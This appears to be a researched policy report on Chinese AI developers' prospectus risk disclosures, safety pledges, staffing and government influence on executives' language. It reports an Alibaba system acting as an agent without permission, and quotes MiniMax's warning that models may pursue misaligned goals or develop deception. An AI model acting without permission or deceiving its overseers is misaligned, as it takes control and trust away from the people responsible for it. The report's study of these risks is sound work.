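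Zhipu and MiniMax both set aside 70% of their proceeds for models. For Zhipu, this is about HK$2.92 billion of the HK$4.17 billion in net proceeds that Qi reports in *China's Zhipu AI launches US$560 million share sale*. For MiniMax, it is about HK$2.67 billion. *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025) reports that around 90% of MiniMax's proceeds will go to research and development. This share is higher because it includes the 20% for developing MiniMax's apps and expanding them around the world, some of which is commercial work.

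MiniMax planned to spread HK$2.67 billion (about US$343 million) from its listing over five years. At its 2025 rate of research spending, the money would last about 17 months, so MiniMax would need much higher revenue or more investors to pay for the rest of the research. It tells investors that it may have to raise more money.

Neither plan has a heading that assigns money to safety. Some of the research money could go to it, since training a model to refuse harmful requests is part of developing the model, but investors cannot tell how much. In its risk factors, MiniMax says that leading companies have to keep investing in "alignment and safety features", among other things, to stay competitive. It also warns that lawsuits over harm to users could force it to spend more on safety. In both cases it treats safety as a business expense and gives no amount.

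In a July 2026 letter, Tang Jie promised resources on the order of ten billion for interpretability. If he meant yuan, that was more than twice the total Zhipu expected to raise from its listing six months earlier. Nothing in the main headings of Zhipu's January plan indicated to investors that such a commitment was coming.

### What MiniMax warns investors about

MiniMax's risk factors fill more than 50 pages, and business risk takes up nearly all of them.

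| Kind of risk | What MiniMax names | Space |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business | Losses, rivals, copyright, export controls, tax, the founders' voting power | Nearly all of it |
| Misuse | Deepfakes, forged documents, disinformation, phishing, banned content | One to two pages |
| Social | Emotional dependence, especially among minors | Part of a paragraph |
| Control | Goals that conflict with people's interests; unexpected planning or deception | One paragraph of about 160 words |

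MiniMax discusses control risk under the heading "AI technologies carry certain inherent safety risks". It writes that as models grow more complex, they may "pursue goals misaligned with user or societal interests", and that advanced systems could develop abilities nobody anticipated, "such as strategic planning or deception". It says fast progress and competitive pressure could make these dangers worse.

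This is more specific than anything Liang Wenfeng told his investors or Wu told his conference audiences about what a powerful AI system might do. It also separates safety from compliance with content rules, which Chinese companies often treat as the same thing. MiniMax discusses banned content in the next paragraph, "in addition to these safety-related concerns", and gives the content rules slightly more space than misaligned goals and deception.

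In this passage, MiniMax doesn't say how it would detect deception, who would decide whether a model was safe to release, or what it would do if a test went badly. It accepts that a model might pursue the wrong goal but doesn't consider whether people could still correct the model or switch it off. As is normal for a risk factor, the paragraph ends with the consequences for the company, which are a damaged reputation, attention from regulators and a loss of users' trust.

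A lawyer may have written the paragraph rather than Yan Junjie, but MiniMax approved it, so its directors can't later claim they hadn't been told about deceptive AI.

MiniMax says more about misuse. It lists fake images, videos and text used for fraud, realistic disinformation, false identities and more convincing phishing. It says that even with a user agreement, it can't control how people use its models. It also warns that authorities could require it to restrict or withdraw products because of what users create with them.

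MiniMax publishes the weights of some of its models, and explains that anyone can then use, modify or redistribute them. The only risks it lists from doing this are commercial and legal, such as rivals building competing products and disputes over licences. It doesn't mention that someone could retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, although it has just described the crimes that such a model could help with.

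MiniMax's prospectus partly obscures the social risk by listing "undue emotional dependence" in a passage on misuse and bad behaviour by users, together with self-harm and suicide. It notes that people have sued other AI companies over such cases. But MiniMax's companion app, known as Talkie abroad and Xingye in China, offers what the company calls "emotionally responsive" virtual characters, so a lonely teenager who grows attached to one is using the app much as its makers intended. This risk is close to the centre of the business, since the app brought in 35% of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 and had about 20 million of its 27.6 million monthly users.

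MiniMax may already have had some trouble of this kind. In December 2024, Apple removed a version of Talkie from its app store in some countries for about two months. MiniMax says Apple gave no reason, and that it knows of no defect or illegality behind the removal. During those months MiniMax changed some of the app's features to improve "risk management and user experience", but it doesn't say which ones or how.

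Job losses from AI don't come up, and MiniMax mentions unemployment only as one of several economic conditions that could reduce demand for its products. The omission is odd because MiniMax's stated aim is to automate the full range of human intellectual tasks, which would put many people's jobs at risk if the company succeeded.

The space MiniMax's prospectus gives each risk mostly reflects how soon that risk could cost investors money. Copyright and other intellectual property take up roughly eight pages. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the company in September 2025 over characters that appeared in videos from its Hailuo service, and MiniMax puts the worst case at US$75 million, more than its revenue for the first nine months of that year. No one had sued it over a deceptive model. The short passage on control is therefore weak evidence that MiniMax's leaders think the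 danger is small.

Several more pages cover American restrictions. Under a rule that took effect in January 2025, Americans who invest in Chinese AI companies may have to notify the US Treasury, or may be barred from investing. MiniMax expects that buying its shares would at most require a notice, partly because of the amount of computing power it uses for training, but it warns that changes in its technology could bring it under the ban. Training a much larger model could therefore cut it off from some American money, which would be a financial reason for caution, separate from safety.

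### If AGI never comes, or if it does

MiniMax warns that its research may "ultimately prove unsuccessful", that results may come late and that other people's inventions could make its technology obsolete. It does not specifically warn that AGI may never arrive. Its warnings would cover a failure to reach AGI, but they would apply equally well to a drug company or a battery maker. Investors wouldn't learn from them that researchers disagree about what today's models lack. Liang was much franker about continual learning at his private meeting.

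MiniMax's prospectus also has no separate warning about the risks of success. The paragraph on misaligned goals comes closest, since it refers to "advanced AI systems" and says that the difficulties grow as models become more complex. A reader has to combine it with the aim on the first page, more than 70 pages earlier, to see that MiniMax is trying to build the kind of system it describes as risky.

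MiniMax also tells investors that it must keep up with rapid innovation or lose customers, and that the rapid pace of AI progress may make safety problems worse. Both statements are reasonable, but MiniMax doesn't say which concern would take priority if they conflicted.

Zhipu's main risks include technological change that could make its models obsolete, dependence on other companies' computing infrastructure, and new Chinese rules on AI. All three are business risks. Concluding that MiniMax is more candid than Zhipu would require first searching Zhipu's risk factors for words such as "misaligned", "deception" and "control", because companies often put warnings about these problems under a general heading.

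### After the listings

Zhipu became bolder once its shares were trading. In a filing of 31 March 2026, under its registered name, Knowledge Atlas offered investors a formula:

> AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale

The company says that more intelligence lets it charge more, and that greater use multiplies the value. It offers its 2025 record as proof, citing the improvement from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5 and its high rankings.

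The formula can't produce a number because intelligence has no agreed unit. It also leaves out costs. If two equally capable models do the same job and one uses ten times as many tokens, the formula gives that model ten times the value, although customers would prefer the other one. More importantly, the formula changes what AGI means. In January AGI was the idea that had inspired Zhipu's founders, and by March it was something whose commercial value the company could demonstrate from the previous year's sales. No product that Zhipu sold in 2025 would pass Tang's own test for AGI, which requires original knowledge on the level of relativity.

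Formal disclosure has also become less important to Zhipu's finances. The public got a detailed plan for the money Zhipu raised in January, but much less detail about the far larger sum it raised in July 2026 through a share sale to professional investors, which doesn't require a prospectus. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026), citing a term sheet that Reuters had seen, reports that the company expected to spend the proceeds on research and development, among other things.

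Later prospectuses may give a fuller account. Zhipu also plans to list in Shanghai and to change its English name to Z.AI Co, according to Stockopedia (2026). That listing would require a new prospectus under mainland rules, and readers could compare its statements on AGI, safety spending and control with those from January. DeepSeek and Moonshot would have to publish similar documents if they go ahead with their own listings. DeepSeek's would be the first text in which Liang had to describe his plans and their risks and was legally answerable for what it said.

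### Allowing for American rules

Comparing these documents with a prospectus from an American developer such as Anthropic requires care. United States rules also require a company to discuss its main risks, and to add a short summary if that discussion runs past 15 pages. The larger difference is that American shareholders can bring a class action when a share price falls, often arguing that the company hid a danger, while Hong Kong has no comparable system. An American company's lawyers therefore have a stronger reason to describe every danger they can think of, including remote ones.

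Anthropic has a further reason to write about harm to the public. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Investors need to know that the company might give up profit for safety, because that could reduce the value of their shares. MiniMax and Zhipu have no such duty, so they don't need to explain one to investors.

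For both reasons, a longer warning from an American company wouldn't show that its leaders were more worried than Yan or Tang. It would be more useful to look for commitments that require spending or could delay a release, such as a budget for safety research, a test a model must pass before release, or a named person with the power to postpone it. MiniMax's paragraph warning about deceptive AI includes none of these.

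## Signed safety pledges and spending on safety

In February 2025, eleven months before its shares began trading, MiniMax signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories agree not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its severe risks within limits. The British and South Korean governments had announced the commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. Although MiniMax had signed, it didn't tell investors in its prospectus what it would do if a model failed a safety test.

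### What the Seoul signatories promised

The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty, but they came with a deadline. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. In eight clauses, the companies promise to:

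1. Assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them and monitor how close each model comes.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risks below those thresholds.
4. Decide in advance what to do when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all.
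5. Keep investing in their ability to do all this.
6. Assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources".
7. Tell the public how they are carrying out the promises, except where this would increase risk or give away too much sensitive commercial information.
8. Explain what part governments, academics and other outsiders play in assessing the risks.

Clauses 2 to 4 matter most. For example, a company might decide that it can't tolerate a model that could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company trains it to refuse such requests, adds a filter and asks testers to get around both. If they succeed and the company can't find a better safeguard, it has promised to hold the model back.

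This promise is harder to keep for companies that publish open weights, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. A filter on a company's own servers doesn't protect a model that anyone can download and retrain, so the company has to judge the risk as if the filter weren't there.

OpenAI's framework shows how specific such a document can be. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, reports that the framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework calls for stronger safeguards at a "High" level of capability and a halt in development at a "Critical" one.

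The commitments have two weaknesses. Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges its own results. The commitments also apply only to "frontier AI", meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company a year behind the leaders could argue that its models aren't covered. Zhipu would struggle to argue that now, because GLM-5.2 reportedly does well against leading American models.

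### Zhipu's missing framework

In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that AGI could transform many aspects of life and called for "robust safety measures to align AI systems with human values and ethical standards". By mentioning alignment, he came closer to addressing the risk of losing control of AI than Chinese executives mostly do on stage. But he didn't name a specific measure, team or budget.

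Zhipu did not publish a framework in time for the Paris summit. METR, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced models, keeps a list of company policies. In early 2025 that list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included Zhipu among the signatories that had not published one.

That July, however, Zhipu said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, that it had published its framework and was implementing it. But METR still listed Zhipu among the companies without a framework when it updated the list in December. According to the institute, Zhipu chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" in its answers for the institute's summer 2026 index. By its own account, the company still hadn't kept its promise about 16 months after the deadline.

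The 2025 answer could have been an honest mistake. Zhipu may have been thinking of an internal document or a filing with Chinese regulators. Clause 7 allows companies to share sensitive details privately with their home government, but it doesn't excuse them from publishing a framework.

Zhipu does have some of the measures a framework would describe. It told the institute in 2025 that it could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and had an emergency plan with a named commander and round-the-clock staff. A year later it said it had also held a live drill. These measures would work for models on Zhipu's own servers, but not for downloaded copies of GLM-5.2.

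Zhipu also said its policy was to notify a regulator if a model exceeded the company's "unacceptable-risk" threshold. Outsiders don't know what that threshold is, who decides whether a model has crossed it, or whether Zhipu would stop development if one did. A published framework should specify all three.

Zhipu says it has an internal plan for keeping AGI under control, but its reason for withholding the plan has changed. In 2025 it said its models hadn't reached AGI yet. In 2026 it said the field was developing quickly and the solutions were still uncertain. The first reason is weak because a control plan is most useful before AGI exists, while outsiders can still find the plan's faults. It also fits badly with Zhipu's March 2026 filing, in which the company treated AGI as already having commercial value.

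### The later Chinese signatories

MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records an update on that date to add new organisations. The promise they signed was due at the Paris summit, three days later.

01.AI's signature is the odder of the two because the company promised to be careful with frontier systems that it no longer planned to build. It had decided a month earlier to stop training its largest models.

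According to METR, neither company had published the framework it had promised by December 2025, though 12 of the 20 signatories had. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that fell short of a framework. The six that had published neither were the three Chinese signatories, Inflection AI of the United States, Mistral of France and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

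### Zhang Peng's other signature

In October 2025 politicians, researchers, religious leaders and others called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported building it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Zhang Peng was the only chief executive of the nine companies it grades to sign the call. The institute found signatures from several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none from those companies' leadership.

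This is the clearest support for restraining AI development from any leader of the seven companies in this account, and it goes much further than the Seoul commitments. It also conflicts with his company's plans. Nine months later, Tang Jie told Zhipu's staff to aim for superintelligence. He wanted alignment work to keep pace, but a company could do that without waiting for scientists to agree or the public to consent.

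Zhang may have signed for himself, not for Zhipu. He also doubted that full superintelligence would arrive by 2030, so he may have thought a ban would barely affect Zhipu for years. In either case, the signature is better evidence about Zhang than about how Zhipu will behave.

### The Chinese commitments

DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, but both signed a Chinese equivalent. In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance, which is linked to a government think tank, released AI Safety Commitments signed by 17 companies. The signatories include Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). The Future of Life Institute also counts Zhipu as a signatory.

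AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the two sets of commitments as closely matched, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that they use similar language on red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses), transparency and how companies organise safety work. They differ more on what happens when the tests go badly. The alliance had revised its version by July 2025, and the right-hand column below includes wording from the revision.

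| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | By people inside and outside the company, for severe and novel threats | To identify severe threats |
| Thresholds | Limits that somebody can test, with reasons and examples | "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Halting | No development or deployment if risks stay too high | No matching promise |
| Organisation | Clear roles and "sufficient resources" | Safety and risk management teams |
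| Transparency | A published framework, plus models' abilities and limits | Models' abilities and limits |
| Open models | No separate promise | "appropriate security and safety measures" |
| Security | Protection for unreleased model weights | Encrypted operational data; checks for poisoned training data |

The Future of Life Institute compares the Seoul and Chinese commitments with American companies' frameworks. On how companies make their risk limits measurable, it quotes the Seoul requirement that thresholds be testable and marks the Chinese commitments "Not Applicable". It also quotes the Seoul promise to halt, but nothing similar from the Chinese commitments. The English translation of the Chinese text doesn't make clear whether a "baseline" is a limit that a model mustn't cross or just a minimum standard. Even if it is a limit, a company could adopt baselines without promising to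 halt when a model reaches one.

The Chinese text is better on open models. Its wording is vague, but it at least asks for precautions suited to them.

Little public evidence shows whether the companies have kept these promises. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the think tank behind the alliance, published its full security test results for coding models for the first time in November 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Such results can reveal a weak model, but not whether its developer set up a risk team or tested the model before release. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the Chinese companies only slight credit for signing, and one dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

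### Staff, tests and money

| Company | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments | Own published framework | Disclosed safety staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhipu | Signed May 2024 | Signed | None by June 2026 | "10+" technical staff |
| MiniMax | Signed February 2025 | Unclear | None by December 2025 | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Signed | None by June 2026 | Unclear |
| Alibaba | Not signed | Signed | None by June 2026 | Two teams, size unclear |
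| Moonshot, StepFun, ByteDance | Not signed | Unclear | None on METR's list | Unclear |

Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that the size of its safety staff was confidential. In 2026 it described a "Safety Center" with at least ten technical employees. Of the five companies that answered the survey, only Zhipu gave a number. OpenAI, for example, listed its research teams without saying how many people work in them. Zhipu's team handles the immediate safety of its products, such as stopping users from tricking a model into giving banned answers. Zhipu listed no team for longer-term research, including interpretability, which the survey also asked about.

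This makes Tang's July 2026 promise on interpretability look even more ambitious. If he meant ten billion yuan, that would be up to a billion yuan for each of the ten or so people at the Safety Center, who don't specialise in the subject. Zhipu would need to build a new department or spend most of the money on computing power. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its grades don't account for the promise.

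No other company in the table has disclosed a safety budget to compare with this. Signatories to the Seoul commitments promise "sufficient resources" in Clause 6, but a company can claim to have met that standard at any level of spending.

Alibaba has safety staff both in the team that develops its Qwen models and in the group's security division. The institute's reviewers praised the company for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. They also thought it had properly handled a small case of control risk, in which an Alibaba system acted as an agent without permission.

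Zhipu also said in 2025 that it had trained a model to excel at dangerous tasks, to find out how much harm the model could do in the wrong hands. The tests covered biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, persuasion and politics. This kind of evaluation is demanding, and it is particularly relevant to open-weight models because criminals could retrain them in the same way. OpenAI and xAI said they hadn't done such an evaluation for their latest models. But Zhipu's claim is self-reported, and it comes from the same survey in which the company answered incorrectly about the framework.

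The company also agreed that AI models should reason in ways people can follow, a principle that is in tension with ByteDance's work on latent reasoning.

In the 2026 index, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud received a D- overall and DeepSeek an F. All three failed on risk assessment and on planning for the most extreme dangers. The highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+. The institute relies mostly on public information, so a company that discloses little will score badly even if it works hard on safety in private. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer its survey.

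A company could start from an existing Chinese framework instead of writing one from scratch. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, reportedly published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It is said to set "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings, and to cover loss of control as well as misuse. Those details need checking against the document, but if they are right, the framework supplies the thresholds that the industry commitments lack. A company may be using it internally, but none of the three that the institute graded had published a framework of its own.

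### Cheap signals or first steps

One reading of these pledges is that companies gave up almost nothing by signing them. Zhipu signed alongside OpenAI and Google in Seoul, missed the deadline and still sold shares to the public in January 2026. 01.AI signed as it was leaving frontier development. DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments in December 2024, and 17 months later Liang Wenfeng set out his plan for self-improving AI without naming a result that would make him stop.

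The other reading is that companies often make safety promises before they set up the means to keep them. Nvidia published its framework some time after it signed, and xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit but finished it in August 2025. Zhipu once refused to discuss its safety staff but has since said how many it has. It has also added an emergency drill, and Tang's letter could be the next step.

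Some of these improvements probably have little to do with the pledges. Chinese regulations already require companies to control what their chatbots say, and the Future of Life Institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings on frameworks and governance largely to the regulatory environment. Its reviewers called leaving everything to the government "complete passivity". A Chinese executive could fairly reply that regulators, unlike voluntary pledges, can force a company to withdraw a product.

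The evidence supports the second reading reasonably well on emergency planning and product safety, but the first reading fits much better so far on thresholds and halting. None of these companies has published the test result that would make it hold back a model, and writing one down would cost very little compared with training the model.

American signatories have a mixed record too. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic (in February 2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI told the institute that outside safety tests of its model finished only after many of its staff had begun using the model.

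But outsiders could see that the four companies had weakened their safety rules only because the companies had published them. Zhipu has published no such rules, so outsiders might not notice if it made a similar change.

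## Government texts and their effect on what executives say

Chinese regulators can order a company to withdraw a product, so executives have a strong reason to learn what officials want to hear. An executive who promises "controllable" AI or praises open source may be repeating a government text, or may have held the view for years. Officials also sometimes adopt ideas that companies had first. Comparing the dates of executives' statements and government texts helps to separate these cases.

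### AGI in the official texts

| Text | Key phrase in English | AGI or general-purpose AI? | What comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National AI plan, July 2017 | "common AI data models and theories" | Probably general-purpose | Basic research, "oriented toward application" |
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | "the development of general artificial intelligence" | Unclear | Unclear |
| Beijing city's measures, 2023 | "new paths to uncover the potential of AGI" | Both, in different places | Computing power, data and models, then uses |
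| Politburo study session, April 2025 | "strongly oriented toward applications" | Neither term appears | Use |
| AI Plus plan, August 2025 | "broad and deep integration of AI" | Neither term appears | Use |
| Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence" | Probably AGI | Use |
| Xi Jinping's WAIC speech, July 2026 | "always under human control" | Neither term appears | Use, then security |

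The phrase from 2017 comes from a list of subjects for basic research. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, renders it as "common AI data models" in its *Full Translation* (2017). The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, translates it as "general artificial intelligence mathematical models" in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* and treats it as an early national goal. Both translations are possible because "general" can describe either the intelligence or the models. The planners did want systems combining people and machines to "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", so the ambition existed before the term became popular.

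The Politburo's sentence on AGI of 28 April 2023 was apparently the first statement attributed to Xi that included the term, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*. The meeting was about the economy, and the sentence came straight after one on electric cars and charging stations. Heide notes that the state-run Economic Daily defined the term as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition requires more than a chatbot but not human-level ability.

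Beijing's city government followed within weeks. In its English version of the measures, the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) writes "AGI" throughout, even for software that answers citizens' requests or helps banks with customer support, where the term can only mean general-purpose AI. But in one item the city promises new theory and research on embodied and brain-inspired intelligence, which sounds much more like AGI. In a related plan, the city expected "artificial general intelligence taking shape" by 2025, according to Global Times. That was a very bold forecast if officials meant human-level AI, but an easy one if they meant large language models.

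The term AGI is missing from the two main national texts of 2025. Helen Toner of CSET pointed out in DigiChina's *Forum* that the official summary of the April study session didn't mention large language models, AGI or superintelligence. In the AI Plus plan, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), called for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also called for new model architectures and more basic theory, but these appear in the plan only after six sections on putting AI to use.

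AGI reappeared in March 2026, in part of one sentence of the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan. The table uses the English wording published by Xinhua, the state news agency, in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Here the term probably does mean AGI, because the planners use a separate phrase, "general-purpose large models", for systems that already exist and so don't need a path to be found. The consultancy Trivium China, in *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, considers the word "exploring" a hedge. Officials may doubt that scaling up today's models is the only way to AGI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

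The rest of the plan is mostly about using AI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, says the previous plan treated AI mainly as frontier science, while this one concentrates on productive deployment. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the government's tone "remarkably subdued".

The Jamestown Foundation argues that this reading misses the strategy, because Beijing expects frontier research and wide use to strengthen each other. Its best evidence comes from local governments. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai launched a programme in April 2025 that divided AGI into subfields. Its case about the national texts is weaker, because it counts agents and large models as "applied AGI", a standard that almost any AI policy would meet. It also says the AI Plus targets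 are linked to AGI, but the numerical ones measure adoption. The later Five-Year Plan gives the argument some support, but not enough to show that AGI is central.

### What was new in Xi's speech

Xi's best-known earlier remarks on AI came from closed Politburo sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries. On 17 July 2026 he spoke publicly at WAIC. In the official English version of the speech, *Full text* (2026), he asks how people should "get along with thinking machines" but doesn't mention AGI.

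In his WAIC speech, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" (失控). Officials had wanted "controllable" (可控) AI since 2017, but they use that word for several things. In April 2025, for example, Xi wanted an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software, meaning one that didn't depend on foreign suppliers, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). "Loss of control" is harder to read that way. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech that this was Xi's first known mention of such risks specifically for AI. In January he had warned of them at a Politburo session on future technologies in general.

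Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) without defining them. Inherent risks presumably come from the AI system itself, such as a flaw in a model's design, and secondary risks from its effects on the world, such as unemployment. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group found the phrase's prominence notable. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it briefly among other topics, but Xi made it the second of his four points. Nine days earlier he had told scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", which Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) called a rhetorical escalation.

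In his first point, Xi encouraged "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing." His support for open source was a continuation, but many people had expected a retreat. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China says they expected one because frontier models cost so much to train that companies are tempted to keep them closed, and because stronger open models are more dangerous to release. She thinks Beijing sees a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She also expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish.

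Specialists disagree about whether any of this reflects worry about alignment. Arcesati thinks "inherent" could refer to flaws in model design, but she isn't convinced. A day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay that took a wider view of human control, including the preservation of human judgement and power. By that standard, people could lose control just by leaving too many decisions to machines that followed instructions exactly. Lu sees a real change in posture. She writes that leaders considered the dangers of foundation models distant when Chinese models lagged, but now need to take up concerns that other countries share if they want to lead. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

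A similar dispute arose in 2025, after Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called this Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to then. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that Xi had not described any specific danger.

In 2026, Xi listed "malicious use" and human control separately, so he seems to recognise control risk as distinct from misuse. But he gave no example of a model that deceives people or resists correction, even though MiniMax had told its investors about deceptive models six months earlier. Officials had access to the idea too, since Beijing's city government had called for work on "intent alignment" in 2023, according to Heide. Public funding for that research, or a rule requiring companies to test for deception, would be better evidence of concern than another speech.

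### How official language could reach executives

Meetings are the most direct way for the government to influence what executives say. In January 2025 Liang Wenfeng took part in a symposium, reportedly hosted by Premier Li Qiang, where officials invited opinions on government policy. Reuters' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* (2025) describes television pictures of him among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned companies. In February he reportedly attended Xi Jinping's symposium with private business leaders. Executives could also influence officials at such meetings, since the officials in January had asked for Liang's views.

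Companies also need official approval for their products. Models that could sway public opinion on a large scale have to pass a security assessment, and Beijing's city government promised to guide developers through the assessment and through filing their algorithms. An application is easier to approve if the company already describes its product in the regulator's terms.

Government money may also influence what executives say. In the AI Plus plan, the State Council promised more long-term capital and told officials to make full use of government procurement. A state-backed fund already has voting rights in DeepSeek. Local subsidies may affect vocabulary even more directly. According to the Jamestown Foundation, winners of a "general AI" competition in Anhui could qualify for large provincial subsidies, so developers of ordinary large models had a good reason to call them "general AI".

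The State Council also ordered stronger "propaganda and guidance" to build agreement around AI Plus. The day after it released the plan, China Daily's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) quoted experts and company executives who praised it. A newspaper looking for praise is unlikely to have quoted an executive with doubts, so such articles are poor evidence of what business leaders generally think.

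Samm Sacks of New America, who attended WAIC in 2026, observed that companies interpret officials' careful language and "may benefit from aligning with" it. That gives companies a motive to align with officials' language, but it doesn't show that they do.

### Testing the influence with dates

If official texts shape executives' language, an executive should start using a phrase after it appears in an official text, and with roughly the same meaning. Knowing how the executive spoke to other audiences at the time also helps to judge this influence.

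The setting explains the difference between two of Eddie Wu's 2025 speeches better than the date does. In September, four weeks after the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan, he told Alibaba's customers about the road to superintelligence. In November, he opened his speech at Wuzhen with the plan.

The slogan is also older than the plan. The premier used it in his 2024 work report, and the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform published its *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* the same year. Counting only from August 2025 could therefore make an existing habit look like an effect of the plan. In November 2023, before either 2024 text, Robin Li of Baidu complained about the constant redevelopment of foundation models. Baidu had its own commercial reasons to prefer applications, and officials had favoured them since 2017, so the dates can't establish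 who influenced whom.

On open source, the influence probably ran mostly from companies to the government. Openness was a principle of the 2017 plan, but officials grew more enthusiastic after Chinese open models succeeded. Liang was defending open source in July 2024, and MiniMax began releasing its main language models openly around January 2025. Seed Daily reported that Premier Li promised in July 2025 to "actively promote" open-source AI. In March 2026, he boasted that Chinese models led the world's open-source community.

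The government's influence is less clear in the case of Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, who changed his mind in favor of open models between February 2024 and March 2026. The official push for open models and DeepSeek's success both came in that period, and his statements alone aren't enough to distinguish their effects.

Several companies spoke about "loss of control" before Xi did at WAIC. MiniMax published its warning about misaligned goals before it listed in January 2026. In March, Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, cautioned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control, according to AI Safety in China. Tang Jie's letter on safety at Zhipu came out six days before the WAIC speech, but three days after Xi's "double-edged sword" remark. Zhipu could have added a paragraph in response to that remark, but it probably could not have planned a research programme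 that might cost ten billion yuan in three days.

The months after the speech are a better test, because Xi himself had by then used the phrase. It still did not become standard language for company leaders. Tang did go on to discuss the risks that self-improving AI creates for human oversight. But Wu doesn't mention losing control in the published accounts of his September keynote, and Zhu Wenjia didn't mention it when he explained ByteDance's route to AGI in December.

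Liang's patriotism also predates his contact with the leadership. It was already clear in his July 2024 interview, half a year before the first symposium. Officials may even have invited him partly because he already talked that way.

Official influence explains Alibaba's talk of superintelligence least well. Wu announced the goal a month after a national plan that did not mention it, and Afra traces much of his language to Silicon Valley. The Jamestown Foundation quotes Wu as evidence that the Party-state considers general intelligence attainable, but this assumes that he was speaking for the state, which is the point in dispute.

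State media also published the opposite view. In *Superintelligence development* (Zeng, 2026), China Daily excerpted a People's Daily commentator's interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng warned that small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe, and said it was "better to slow down a bit". China Daily added that his views weren't necessarily its own. Seven months later, and two months after Xi's speech, Wu again presented superintelligence as Alibaba's goal. Evidently a large company can pursue a goal that officials haven't endorsed, at least while it also builds the data centres and business software they want.

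### Agreement, borrowing and silence

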